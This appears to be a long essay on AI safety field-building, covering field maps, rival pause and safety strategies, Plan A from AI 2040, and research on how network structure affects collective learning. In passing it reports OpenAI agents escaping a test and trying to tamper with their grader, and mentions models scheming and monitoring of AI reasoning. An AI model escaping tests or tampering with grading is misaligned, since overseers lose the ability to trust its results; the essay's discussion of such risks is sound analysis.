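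### SyDFAIS, a proposal to model the whole field

The Systemic Design Framework for AI Safety Field-Building, or SyDFAIS, goes furthest towards a map of interactions. A student on a BlueDot Impact course proposed it in January 2025 after about 20 hours of research. It adapts a general method for complicated social problems and uses BlueDot as its example. There are seven steps:

1. **Frame the system:** list the actors, what they do and where they are.
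2. **Listen to it:** ask them how they work together, what gets in the way and whom they trust.
3. **Understand it:** work out what causes what, and where a small change might have a large effect.
4. **Define the desired future:** agree on what would be better for individuals, organisations and society.
5. **Explore the possibilities:** compare actions that could bring this about, including combinations of them.
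6. **Plan the change:** set out what should happen in the short, middle and long term, with the assumptions and risks.
7. **Foster the transition:** try small projects, connect the ones that work and help others adopt them.

Most existing maps stop at the first step, so they provide only the first of Endsley's levels of awareness, knowing what is there. The second step is harder because it requires interviews in which people have to admit that they distrust a funder or never read a rival group's work. MATS's interviews covered part of this, but only for hiring and supervision.

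The third step looks for feedback loops, in which an effect influences its own cause. In a reinforcing loop, each round strengthens the next. The proposal's example is an organisation whose good research attracts money, which pays for more research and increases the organisation's influence. This loop could help a strong group grow, but it could also keep money flowing to a famous group after a newer one has overtaken it.

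A balancing loop pushes back against a change. In the example given, media coverage raises public concern, which leads to hasty policies that reduce useful safety work. Nothing leads back to media coverage, so this is a chain rather than a loop. If less safety work caused more accidents, coverage would increase and the loop would reinforce itself, making the problem grow. If it instead left fewer researchers to warn journalists, coverage might fall, and the loop would balance and correct the problem.

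The proposal doesn't estimate how strong these effects are or how long they take. Someone using it could draw a plausible diagram that gets the most important effect wrong. Interviews could help identify the effects, but checking them would require records of what happened after a grant ended or a company withdrew access.

There is no sign that BlueDot or anyone else has carried out the seven steps. The proposal used BlueDot as a worked example and drew on desk research and two conversations, one with someone at BlueDot and one with someone at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Its author also found no comparison of how the underlying method had performed in other fields. SyDFAIS is a reasonable set of questions, but it has no results yet to judge it by.

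### Has a map changed anyone's decision?

The makers of the AISafety.com map describe the first version as a popular reference tool, but popularity doesn't show how people used it. Commenting on the announcement of the second version, one reader said they had made a small donation after using the site's separate donation guide, but wasn't sure whether the map itself was useful. Another pointed out that a critic of the AI safety movement had used the map in an article.

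Some lists are meant to affect decisions directly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) recommends charities to donors, drawing on his work as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Gates's *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) introduces campaign groups that Gates considers badly underfunded. The groups wrote most of the descriptions themselves, and nobody checked them independently. Both lists may well have brought in donations, but neither includes evidence of this.

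No published case shows that any of these maps caused a funder to change a grant, an employer to hire someone or a researcher to choose a different project. Such cases may have gone unreported, because a grantmaker who finds an organisation on a map and supports it six months later probably won't mention the map. A directory probably has little effect on hiring, though, since MATS Research found that hiring relies on personal recommendations.

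A funder could find out fairly easily whether people use maps. It could ask applicants how they found the funder, and ask its own staff whether a map had led them to a project or made them reject one as a duplicate. If maps almost never played a part, the people who maintain them could spend their time on something else.

### Could AI keep the maps up to date?

Maintaining a map gets less attention than launching one. In 2024 AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, was short of money and looking for people to enter data for little or no pay. The MATS contractor hopes that AI tools will read websites and update the maps automatically.

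AI tools could probably do much of the searching for changes that maps need to include. Suppose 15 of the 300 organisations on a map close or change substantially each month. A tool that detects 90% of those changes would find about 14. If it also wrongly reports a change at 5% of the other 285, it would raise about 14 false alarms. About half its reports would be wrong, so a person would need to check them before publication, but that would mean checking about 28 organisations instead of 300.

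Some organisations would still be hard to classify because the public information about them is thin or misleading. Safe Superintelligence, an AI company that has raised $3 billion, has so little on its website that the MATS contractor at first thought it was a fake. Based on that website, a tool might mark the company as inactive. It might also list a defunct organisation as active because its website is still online. If other tools then copied the mistake, a funder could find the same false entry in three places and take this as confirmation.

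Better tools could also reveal plans that organisations had not meant to share. Suppose three groups with the same funder each advertise for a lobbyist in the same state capital. Each advertisement is harmless on its own, but opponents who used an AI tool to read all three could guess that the groups were preparing a bill, and start organising against it before it was introduced. A map of interactions would make such guesses easier than a list would, because it would already show how the groups were connected.

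Mowshowitz leaves a charity off his list if it asks, whatever its reason. This protects groups that publicity could harm, but donors can't tell whether a missing charity asked to be left off or didn't impress him. A public map could instead list every group's name, subject and contact details, but include its plans only if the group agreed. Such a map might not show whether two funders were about to pay for the same campaign, so they would have to ask.

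## Do rival strategies undercut each other, and would one plan help?

Many of the organisations on these maps want opposite things. Some want governments to stop the race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Others expect the race to go on and try to make it less dangerous. Each side has accused the other of making its work harder, and some people think the field would do better with one public plan.

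### Stopping the race or making it safer

In October 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, divided the AI safety community into two camps. He described one as wanting to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think somebody will inevitably build it, because of competition, weak regulation or China, so they want it to be their own company or country. The other camp says nobody should race, because the result would be uncontrollable AI, tyranny or extinction.

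Many people in the first camp would not accept that description. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply by a researcher who also wants the race to stop, describes two plans instead. Plan 1 is to get countries to stop the race together and build superintelligence only once people know how to do it safely. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if nobody can stop the race. Someone who thinks alignment is almost hopeless in a race will probably choose Plan 1, while someone who thinks alignment needs only a moderate effort, or that an international halt is even harder, will choose Plan 2.

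People can hear the whole argument for stopping and still disagree. One participant in the discussion that followed had taken people through it step by step and found that some rejected a few of the steps. They might think that an AI is fairly easy to keep correctable if its makers don't push its abilities too far, or that its abilities are unlikely to jump suddenly. Some also worry that a longer halt would create more chances for something to go wrong, and that the bureaucracy needed to enforce it might stifle harmless research too.

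*Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that because Plan 1 gets so much less money, even someone with more hope for Plan 2 should expect extra funding to do more good in Plan 1. Suppose Plan 1 gets $20 million a year and Plan 2 gets $400 million, and that doubling a plan's budget raises its chance of working by one percentage point for Plan 1 and four for Plan 2. Another $20 million would double Plan 1's budget and add one point, but it would increase Plan 2's budget by only 5% and add about 0.3 points.

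These figures are invented, and they leave out any harm one plan does to the other. If the extra campaigning for a halt reduced Plan 2's chance of success by more than about 0.7 percentage points, the money would have done more good in Plan 2.

### What each side says the other costs it

People who want to stop the AI race say that safety researchers make AI companies look respectable. A commenter on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* argued that some safety researchers defend the companies because they profit from them or hope to work there. The commenter compared this with virology, where few people concerned about dangerous viruses start a company to work on them more carefully than its competitors. Others hold Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly responsible for starting the race that the company now gives as its reason for competing.

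*Plan 1 and Plan 2* suggests that some people at the companies mainly want status, and have persuaded themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they would do it most safely. Sincere supporters of Plan 2 often belong to the same communities, so they may become reluctant to say in public that a halt would be good, even if they think so.

Caution can hold campaigners back as well. Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, recalls advice to the campaign group ControlAI to talk about current issues because of the "downside risks" of talking about extinction. ControlAI ignored the advice. In little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 have supported its campaign on superintelligence and binding regulation. This is good evidence that politicians will listen to such warnings, but weaker evidence that they will act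 on them, since supporting a campaign is much easier for a lawmaker than voting for a strict law.

The opposite complaint is that campaigners use up shared political goodwill. An official who has just dealt with an angry protest may not want to meet a researcher from what looks like the same movement. Leicht compares this with the climate movement, where Extinction Rebellion's protests also hurt some of the more moderate groups, but not those with a clearly separate focus.

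Open quarrels may also do harm. A commenter on *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* warned that allies who publicly call each other wrong and stupid give everyone else an excuse to ignore them all. Leicht thinks public disagreement is one of the few ways safety groups can gain credibility. Both may be right, because they have different kinds of disagreement in mind. Lawmakers learn something about a group when it opposes another's bill and explains why, but if it calls the other group's members fools, they mostly learn that the experts don't get on.

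The two sides also need each other. A halt would give researchers more time, and their findings can help make the case for one. If Anthropic caught its own models scheming and published the proof, that might do more to persuade governments to slow AI development than years of campaigning. Public campaigns can make politicians willing to consider ideas they used to dismiss, and they will then want advice from experts they trust.

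### Two campaigns and what followed

In 2023, some safety groups campaigned for a pause in AI development while METR and Anthropic promoted company safety policies. No general pause followed, and Anthropic later dropped its promise to stop. It is hard to blame either campaign for the other's setback. Anthropic listed slow government action and competitors' continued development among its reasons, and a stronger pause campaign might have helped with both.

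Leicht's example of real damage is SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Some safety groups put all their effort into getting it past a party leadership friendly to the technology industry. When this backfired, most other safety groups suffered too, because politicians saw them all as one movement. Leicht doesn't say what the other groups lost, so the size of the damage is unclear, but it did not stop California from passing the weaker SB 53 a year later.

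Leicht wants the movement to separate its demands so that one group's failure doesn't hurt the others. Many safety organisations now report what experts agree on, study policies, lobby politicians and campaign in public, and these jobs interfere with each other. When one organisation both reports the scientific consensus and demands a particular law, its opponents can dismiss the scientists as activists. A researcher who hopes to advise a government of either party doesn't want to work for a group that has just attacked one of them. Leicht wants more organisations to do only one of these jobs, and some to cover a single subject, such as AI agents or security.

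He would also like some groups to belong openly to one side of politics. A group that Republicans regard as their own can help write the party's plans and put forward its own people for government jobs, something a neutral group can't do. Nationality matters for similar reasons. Senator Ted Cruz attacked the British research organisation GovAI over its policy work and portrayed it as a foreign agent. Specialised groups might also find new funders, since many more donors care about jobs or national security than about AI safety itself.

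One attempt to coordinate American AI safety advocates helped somewhat, but the organisations had different funders, principles and interests. The organiser concluded that telling groups about each other's work would not make them drop their own and choose a single task. Sharing that information might still stop two groups from lobbying the same senator at the same time.

### The plan nobody wrote down

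Groups can also follow the same plan without ever agreeing to one. *Have we already lost?* (2026) is a retrospective in several parts by someone who worked on METR's original proposal for company safety policies. It sets out what its author understood the AI safety community's plan to be in mid-2024:

1. Buy time, mainly by getting companies to promise that they would stop if tests showed danger.
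2. Build AI systems that could double or triple the speed of research, and keep them safe enough to use.
3. Use their work to solve the technical and political problems that remained before superintelligence arrived.

The community put much effort into this. Some people joined or supported Anthropic, hoping to do research there, set an example with voluntary promises and gain a say in decisions. Others built tests for dangerous capabilities or developed safety methods that worked on existing models but might fail on later ones. The third step got the least attention, and many people hoped to improvise it when the time came.

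By April 2026 the first step had gone badly. Most companies' policies were less strict than Anthropic's, many did not mention withdrawing a model, and xAI had plausibly broken its own policy. AI was improving quickly, which left less time for everything else, and the Trump administration openly opposed AI safety as a cause. Ambitious research programmes, including some meant to understand models thoroughly or prove things about them, had not produced a breakthrough.

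The second step had gone better. *Have we already lost?* reports that improvised safety methods kept working on more capable models than some people had expected. Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI in model quality, despite having less computing power. The retrospective also cites as reassuring that models had not tried to sabotage the work of the companies that made them. That argument is weaker now than it was in April, because in July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and tried to tamper with the system grading them.

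The plan's success at Anthropic created another risk. By the author's estimate, the company now employs more than half of the field's talent, counting skilled people more heavily. If Anthropic is wrong about an important question, or if money and status distort its judgement, much of the field will be wrong with it. *Have we already lost?* even says that the community no longer really exists independently of the company. Several commenters thought this was exaggerated, especially for policy work. One accepted it as plausible for technical research, because many worrying behaviours appear only in large models.

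This account is one person's recollection, written very quickly. A commenter called it "the Constellation Plan", after the Berkeley nonprofit that hosts safety researchers, and said that other groups had worked to keep different plans possible. But even if only one influential circle followed the plan, that circle took much of the risk people associate with a written plan, which is that everyone makes the same mistake. It did so without a document that outsiders could criticise, and nobody was clearly responsible for the third step.

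The author answers no to the question in the title. Some of the remaining hope rests on the public, which is deeply sceptical of AI, though mostly because of worries about jobs and electricity.

### The case for one public plan

Supporters of a single plan want to expose gaps like that third step. They suggest asking whether AI would be safe if a given project succeeded completely. A perfect method for controlling untrustworthy AI would not solve the deployment problem. A treaty between the United States and China would not bind other countries, and someone would have to enforce it. Each group can finish its own part while problems that no group saw as its responsibility remain unsolved.

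Close cooperation between groups working on the same problem won't necessarily reveal such gaps. Suppose three groups study how to catch a misbehaving AI by reading the reasoning it writes down before it acts. They meet every month, share their code and never repeat each other's experiments. If AI companies then switch to models whose reasoning people can't read, nobody will be able to use the groups' work, however well they coordinated. They also needed to know what the companies would do and what the rest of the field was relying on them for.

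The proposed remedy is a plan short enough to explain in a sentence or two, with more detail under each part. The community would treat it as the best plan so far and replace it when somebody produced a better one. Critics who pointed out problems would ideally also suggest an alternative, so that people weren't left without a plan.

On this view, even a bad plan is useful if it is public. For example, a plan might rely on governments detecting secret training runs from their electricity use. A critic would object that training an equally capable model takes less computing power every year, so the runs will get harder to spot. Engineers could then work on another way to detect them, and funders would know why that work was worth funding. Without the plan, each group might have kept assuming that someone else had dealt with enforcement.

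### BlueDot's attempt

BlueDot Impact has gone further than most in trying to work out how to make such a plan. One member of its team spent more than 100 hours on AI safety strategy in a single month. BlueDot defines a plan as a set of actions that answers "who does what, when, how and why?", and its checklist has four essential requirements:

- **Sufficient:** if people did everything in the plan, the world would be in a good state.
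- **Action-orientated:** it tells people what they could do, and does not merely describe events.
- **Feasible:** it doesn't depend on powerful actors doing much that is against their interests.
- **Encompassing:** it covers every country and the whole period until the danger has passed.

BlueDot thinks most existing plans fail. Some assume everyone will cooperate, while others name a goal, such as solving alignment, without explaining how to reach it. A good plan should also be specific enough to leave out some of the people who now work in AI safety, though few organisations would volunteer to be left out.

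BlueDot describes 11 methods for making a plan. In the most thorough, the planner starts from a list of risks, writes several scenarios for each, breaks each scenario into steps, and looks for ways to interrupt every step. In a bioterrorism scenario, someone gains access to a capable AI, gets instructions from it, buys materials, makes a pathogen and releases it, and the pathogen spreads. Training the AI to refuse could keep the person from getting instructions, and checks on equipment sales could block the purchase.

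This method quickly becomes unmanageable. About five risks gave BlueDot around 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of interventions. Language models could do a rough first pass, but they needed a lot of guidance and their suggested interventions were never quite good enough. The method also worked badly for slower dangers, such as people gradually losing control to AI systems. These dangers come from many institutions failing at once, including those meant to correct the others, so there is no single chain of steps to interrupt.

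Combining the interventions into a plan was "extremely difficult", partly because some of them conflict. Keeping the weights of powerful models secret makes misuse harder but concentrates power in the few organisations that have them. Other interventions need institutions that could not easily coexist, or take years when a law is due within months. With 1,000 interventions, 499,500 pairs might conflict, and a planner who had checked them all would still have to decide which interventions mattered most.

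BlueDot then tried working backwards from success. It divided the route into five milestones:

1. It becomes technically possible to control or align very capable AI.
2. Developers release only AI that meets this standard.
3. Those who run the AI don't use it to dominate everyone else.
4. Most people keep some economic power as machines take over their work.
5. People live in abundance and use AI to tackle the problems that remain.

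Different groups could take responsibility for different milestones. But the milestones don't follow a strict order, because a struggle over power could begin long before developers had agreed on what to release. The method was best at finding work that would help with several milestones, such as buying time, training people and building relationships with politicians. These are sensible priorities, but they don't settle what a particular organisation should do next.

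Another method matches the field's strengths with its opponents' weaknesses. For example, reckless companies might lose staff over safety concerns, and everyone depends on a handful of firms for chips. This method produced some promising ideas, but they were again separate, and the planner still had to combine them.

### Who would follow it?

The most obvious objection to a single plan is that nobody has the authority to impose it. A funder can refuse to pay for work outside the plan, but AI companies, universities and governments don't need the funder's money. People also can't easily change jobs to suit a plan. An expert on the inner workings of neural networks may need years to become a useful treaty lawyer, and the plan will probably have changed by then.

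The field may also be unable to follow a common plan. As AI improves, more people realise what it might do, and they respond in their own ways. A trade union, a bishop and a computer scientist may all become worried at the same time, but they haven't joined an organisation and have no reason to accept a shared set of priorities. A little more coherence might help, but the problem is too complicated and uncertain to entrust to a single plan.

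Disagreement about the risk is more fundamental than disagreement about tasks. Someone who mainly fears that a few companies will gain too much power may want those companies to publish their models, while someone who mainly fears terrorists will want the models kept private. Each would see the other's contribution to the plan as harmful, and a vote wouldn't change that. A plan vague enough for both to sign would probably leave out whether to publish.

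A single plan could also lead the whole field into the same mistake if it rests on a wrong idea about how AI will develop, and people with a better idea might find no money for it. Supporters reply that the plan could reserve money for alternatives, or have everyone try different things if that turned out to be best. But this helps only with mistakes that the planners can imagine making. If they are confident that an AI can't fool its testers, they will see little reason to fund a backup in case it does.

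Opponents can read a public plan too. A company that wanted to avoid inspections could study how inspectors planned to catch it. The planners could publish the aims and the jobs that need doing while keeping the details private. But outsiders can't find flaws in details they haven't seen, so the plan would lose some of the scrutiny meant to improve it.

A decentralised approach would accept that no one is in charge. A few people would try to understand the whole problem and notice what was missing. Everybody else would choose one thing they could do well, review that choice from time to time, and make their results easy for others to build on. They would also say what their work didn't cover, because a gap is most dangerous when people believe somebody has filled it. Under this approach, the lack of an agreed definition of the problem is partly a strength, since a community with one exact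 definition could easily neglect whatever that definition left out.

This is closer to how the field already works, and it has its own weaknesses. Organisations gain money and status by appearing to have a subject covered, so asking them to be candid may not be enough, though independent reviewers could check their claims. People who feel responsible for the whole problem may also be tempted to take drastic steps alone, which risks the unilateralist's curse. Some conflicts, such as the one over publishing models, remain even when everyone does their own job well.

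### Plans for different amounts of political will

A more modest approach is to prepare several plans and choose between them according to what politicians are willing to do. The most detailed recent attempt is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on in July. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research. *AI 2040* recommends one course, Plan A, and briefly describes four others, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). The last column of the table shows roughly how much political will each would need.

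| Plan | What happens | Who would have to be willing |
|---|---|---|
| S | Governments shut down the development of superintelligence | The United States, China and others, for a long time |
| A | The United States and China slow down together and inspect each other's data centres | Both governments, for a decade or more |
| B | The United States sabotages rival projects to gain time | One government |
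| C | The leading developer uses up its lead by spending the time on safety | One company or government |
| D | The race continues | Nobody |

Under Plan A, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find existing chips and move them to data centres that both could inspect. They would then let AI improve at an agreed pace. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040 instead of 2030.

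In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains why the plan doesn't simply stop for fifty years. Treaties tend to collapse. Russia and the United States let their last nuclear arms treaty expire in 2026, and the 2015 agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Each side might also hide some chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them, so a country with ten million could keep 150,000 secret. Building a decisive advantage with so few would take more than a decade, which gives the two countries a limited time to finish.

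It is less of a problem here if opponents read the plan, because the plan already assumes that each country will cheat as much as it can. Getting China and the United States to agree to it is harder. Alexander thinks China would agree because it is losing the race and would gain from a tie. Some critics reply that no deal would satisfy both countries, because China would refuse to stay behind and the United States would refuse to give up its lead.

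People who disagree about strategy have still found something to support in Plan A. Greenblatt thinks it is unlikely to happen but worth pushing for, because even a partial version would bring useful inspections and openness. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who favours a shutdown, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that trying it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research first felt that Plan A needed too many unlikely things to go right, then decided that this was because the problem is hard.

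Critics soon found flaws and proposed changes, as supporters of a public plan would have predicted. Plan A requires AI research to be open, so that each country can see what the other is doing. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader objected that someone might publish a method for training a dangerous AI on modest hardware, and wanted secrecy instead, with American and Chinese researchers stationed in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the method, and either could use it in secret. A third suggestion was to restrict the supply of chips much more and worry less about new methods, which might gain 15 to 30 years. The AI Futures Project's side conceded that Plan S might be better than Plan A. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls Plan A the best published blueprint but describes people's behavior as its weakest point.

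So far this has led to more debate than work. *AI 2040* is also mainly a plan for two governments, so a nonprofit with ten staff would have to work out its own part. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A thread* wondered who such scenarios are for, since much of this one seemed too strange to persuade politicians. Alexander answers that governments in a crisis reach for whatever plan is available. He also hopes voters will use the plan as a minimum standard and ask politicians with other ideas whether theirs would turn out as well.

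Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, would rather muddle through than plan at all. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad strategy, and adds that people who muddle through still benefit from having considered their options.

A set of conditional plans lets groups cooperate without first agreeing on what is politically possible. Equipment that shows what a data centre is doing would be useful under Plans A and S, and methods for getting safe work out of an untrustworthy AI would help under Plans A, C and D. A funder who doesn't know which plan governments will choose could reasonably pay for both the equipment and the methods. Other preparations conflict. If American agencies prepared to sabotage Chinese projects, as Plan B requires, China would have less reason to trust them with the inspections in Plan A.

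Somebody also has to decide when to change plans. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25% or a terrible pandemic. If enough of them occurred within a fixed time, everyone would become more open to slowing down. Both sides could accept this because only the worried people expect the signs to appear. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make the agreement and why anyone would keep it, since people have ignored many earlier red lines.

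## Does a shared picture make groups work better?

A shared picture, like a single plan, could lead a whole field into the same mistake. If everyone reads the same results and draws the same conclusion, they may all give up on a good idea at once. Nobody has tested this in AI safety, for example by telling some research groups more than others about their rivals' work and comparing what they produce. The best evidence comes from philosophy, psychology, medicine and charity work, and it is mixed.

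### Working on the less promising method

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can photograph it with X-rays, or they can guess and build models from toy parts. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use X-rays. But only the models would have worked, so the chemists haven't found the structure.

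Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the tenth person on one method usually adds much less than the first person on another. In one version of Kitcher's argument, a method with *n* people working on it has a *p*(1 − e<sup>−*kn*</sup>) chance of success. The chance rises towards *p* as more people join, and a higher *k* makes it rise faster. Suppose there are ten chemists, *k* is 0.5, *p* is 50% for X-rays and 30% for models, and the two methods never both work. The chance of finding the structure is 49.7% if all ten chemists use X-rays, and 73.5% if six use X-rays and four build models.

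Kitcher thinks ambition could lead some of them to build models. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all ten use X-rays, each has about a 5% chance of the prize, but the first to switch to models would have a 12% chance. Without anyone assigning the work, chemists would keep switching until seven used X-rays and three built models. The community would then have a 71.8% chance of success, which is nearly as good as with the best split.

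The chemists can do this only if they know how many people are using each method, just as the four research teams earlier needed to know who was working on which part. They may also need to switch methods together. If a method shows no results until several people work on it, a lone chemist gains nothing by switching, and everyone may stay where they are. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a group at once. A funder could do the same by paying for a team instead of one researcher.

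Stubborn scientists have sometimes turned out to be right. In the 1920s and 1930s, most geologists thought physics had ruled out Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing it, and it was largely right. Joseph Priestley was just as stubborn about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, and he was wrong. Kitcher thinks it still wasn't bad for chemistry that someone tried every way to save the theory.

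His argument assumes that everyone can judge the methods' chances of success, which he admits is an idealisation. It also assumes that researchers are rewarded for being different. But a researcher who depends on grants may do better by agreeing with her funder, especially in a field where one funder supplies most of the money.

### When researchers hear too much

Kevin Zollman looked for a way to keep several approaches alive without asking anyone to work on something they thought was a dud. In Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, medical researchers choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they all know, and a new one that might be better or worse. The model has four steps:

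1. Each researcher starts with an estimate of how likely the new treatment is to be better.
2. Those whose estimate is above 50% test the new treatment. The rest use the old one and learn nothing about the new one.
3. Everyone updates their estimate from their own results and those of the researchers they are in touch with.
4. They all choose again. The process ends when nobody is testing the new treatment, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

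Suppose four researchers put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two test it, because their estimates are above 50%. The treatment really is better, but each test has a 40% chance of suggesting that it is worse, so there is a 16% chance that both do. If that happens and all four researchers see both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%, and nobody will test the treatment again or discover the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been 56% and she would have tried again.

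The difference grows if the researchers run a second round of equally unreliable tests. By the end of it, the chance that they have abandoned the better treatment is about 25% if they share everything and about 6% if they share nothing. But without sharing, the two who started out sceptical would never learn that the new treatment was better, so the group needs some communication.

Zollman simulated three kinds of group 10,000 times each, at several sizes. In a ring, each researcher hears from two neighbours. A wheel is a ring in which one researcher is also in touch with everyone, and in a complete network everyone hears from everyone else. Groups in a ring found the better treatment most often, followed by those in a wheel and then those in a complete network. Complete networks were the fastest and rings the slowest.

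He then tried every possible network of three to six people. The six-person networks succeeded between 80% and 90% of the time, and four of the five most reliable had so few links that cutting any one would have split the group. Unlucky results did more harm in well-connected groups. After a disappointing round, four times as many people changed treatment in a complete network of six, where everyone is linked to everyone else, as in the most reliable network. When only one person was still testing the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it a round later.

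Zollman (2009) discusses stomach ulcers as a similar case of harmful agreement in science. Some doctors suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, but in 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found none in their stomachs, probably because it used a stain that didn't show them. Most researchers dropped the idea. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

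Disagreement can also last too long. In Zollman's later simulations, researchers who started with extreme opinions and heard little from each other never settled on an answer. A field needs some variety of opinion while the evidence is weak, but it needs to reach agreement once the evidence is strong.

### How often would this happen?

It would happen less often than the first simulations suggest. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with different numbers. Zollman had set the old treatment's success rate at 50% and the new one's at 50.1%. If a researcher tries the new treatment on 1,000 patients, chance alone typically moves the result by about 1.6 percentage points, 16 times the real difference, so misleading results are very common.

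When the new treatment worked 51% of the time, rings of ten researchers found the right answer more often than complete networks of ten, but by less than two percentage points. At 52.5%, the advantage disappeared. It also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1%, complete networks found the right answer 99.12% of the time and rings always did, but the rings took an average of 1,977 rounds instead of 20. If each round took a month, that would be about 165 years instead of less than two.

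Limiting communication therefore helps only when few people are working on a question, their experiments are small and the options are hard to tell apart. Some AI safety research meets these conditions, since only a handful of people may be working on an approach, and they often have to guess how it would perform on AI systems that don't exist yet. Other questions are much easier to answer, such as whether a filter stops a known attack, and researchers lose time if they don't share the answers.

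Rosenstock and colleagues also suggest better ways than secrecy to handle the hard questions. Some researchers can keep investigating the unpopular option, and the field can require more data before it drops any option, while everyone still uses all the evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues cite related work in which some members of the community are biased and try to persuade the others. Well-connected groups did better in that work, which is a good reason for openness in AI safety, where companies report on the safety of their own products.

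### Simulated people and real ones

Many problems have thousands of possible answers instead of two. David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated such a problem in 2007 as a search for the highest point in a hilly landscape. Each simulated person could see only the ground nearby and could climb or jump to the position of someone higher up. When everyone could see everyone, they quickly gathered on the first decent hill. People who could see only a few neighbours were slower but ended up higher on average.

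Winter Mason and Duncan Watts then tried a similar problem on real people in *Collaborative learning in networks*, running 256 online experiments with groups of 16 connected in eight different networks. Players searched a map for oil and could see how some of the others had done. This time the groups in which information spread fastest did best, even though the map had features that should have favoured groups in which it spread slowly. According to *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), people copied each other imprecisely, which preserved enough variety for fast communication to help.

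*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports the opposite result from a later experiment with experts. The researchers gave 180 data scientists statistical problems, such as predicting a large company's weekly sales from some of 14 variables. In each of eight trials, two groups worked on the same problem for 15 rounds. Members of one group could see their group's four best solutions, while members of the other could see only the solutions of four neighbours.

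After the first round, the average solution in the fully connected groups was 69% better than in the less connected groups. By the end, the less connected groups had won all eight trials, and their best solutions were 20% better on average. They found the best possible answer in four trials, while the fully connected groups never found it. However, the software returned players to their previous solution whenever a change made it worse, so nobody could accept a worse solution temporarily to reach a better one. Real researchers often accept such setbacks, which might keep a well-connected group from getting stuck.

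How people use the information may explain much of the disagreement. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reports simulations in which well-connected groups outperformed sparse ones when people copied the most common solution they saw, but sparse groups did better when people copied the most successful person.

In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) also let simulated people ask what a neighbour would try next in their position, instead of copying the neighbour's solution. On hard problems, well-connected groups that only copied did worse than the same people working alone, as measured by the best solution found, while groups that asked for advice did better.

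| Study | Who took part | Which groups did better |
|---|---|---|
| Lazer and Friedman | Simulated people who copied | Less connected |
| Mason and Watts | Online players, in groups of 16 | Better connected |
| Brackbill and Centola | 180 data scientists | Less connected |
| Akçakır and colleagues | Simulated people who mostly copied | Less connected |
| Akçakır and colleagues | Simulated people who mostly asked for advice | Better connected |

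AI safety researchers both ask each other for advice and copy each other. A researcher studying debate who asks an interpretability researcher for help with an experiment gets a new idea, and the field still has two approaches. If she instead moves into interpretability because the successful people are there, the field loses some variety. Copying is still useful later, once people know which approach works. Akçakır and colleagues found that groups could get most of the benefits of both by asking for advice first and copying afterwards.

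These are games and simulations with scores that everyone can see. AI safety researchers can't check a score to find out which approach will keep a future AI system under control, so they may copy whoever seems successful, and apparent success is a much worse guide.

### Teams that know who knows what

Psychologists have studied teams much more than networks of rivals. They call a team's common understanding of its work a shared mental model. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 231 correlations from 65 studies of shared mental models and related ideas. Teams with better shared knowledge tended to work together better and be more motivated. Shared knowledge had a correlation of 0.38 with performance, so differences in it would account for about 14% of the differences in performance.

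Performance correlated more strongly with what psychologists call transactive memory (0.44) than with shared mental models (0.32). In transactive memory, members know different things and each knows whom to ask. In an operating team, for example, the surgeon may not know the right dose of anaesthetic but knows who does. For AI safety, this mildly supports directories of who is working on what, and offers weaker support for getting everyone to hold the same view of the problem.

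The studies behind these numbers measured many different things. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, who set out in 2017 to check whether the findings still held, note that the 2010 review found more than 50 terms for team cognition. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010), a separate analysis of 23 studies, examined whether the method of measurement explained the large differences between studies. Correlations also can't show whether the shared picture or the good performance came first, since a team that keeps winning may find it easier to agree on how it works.

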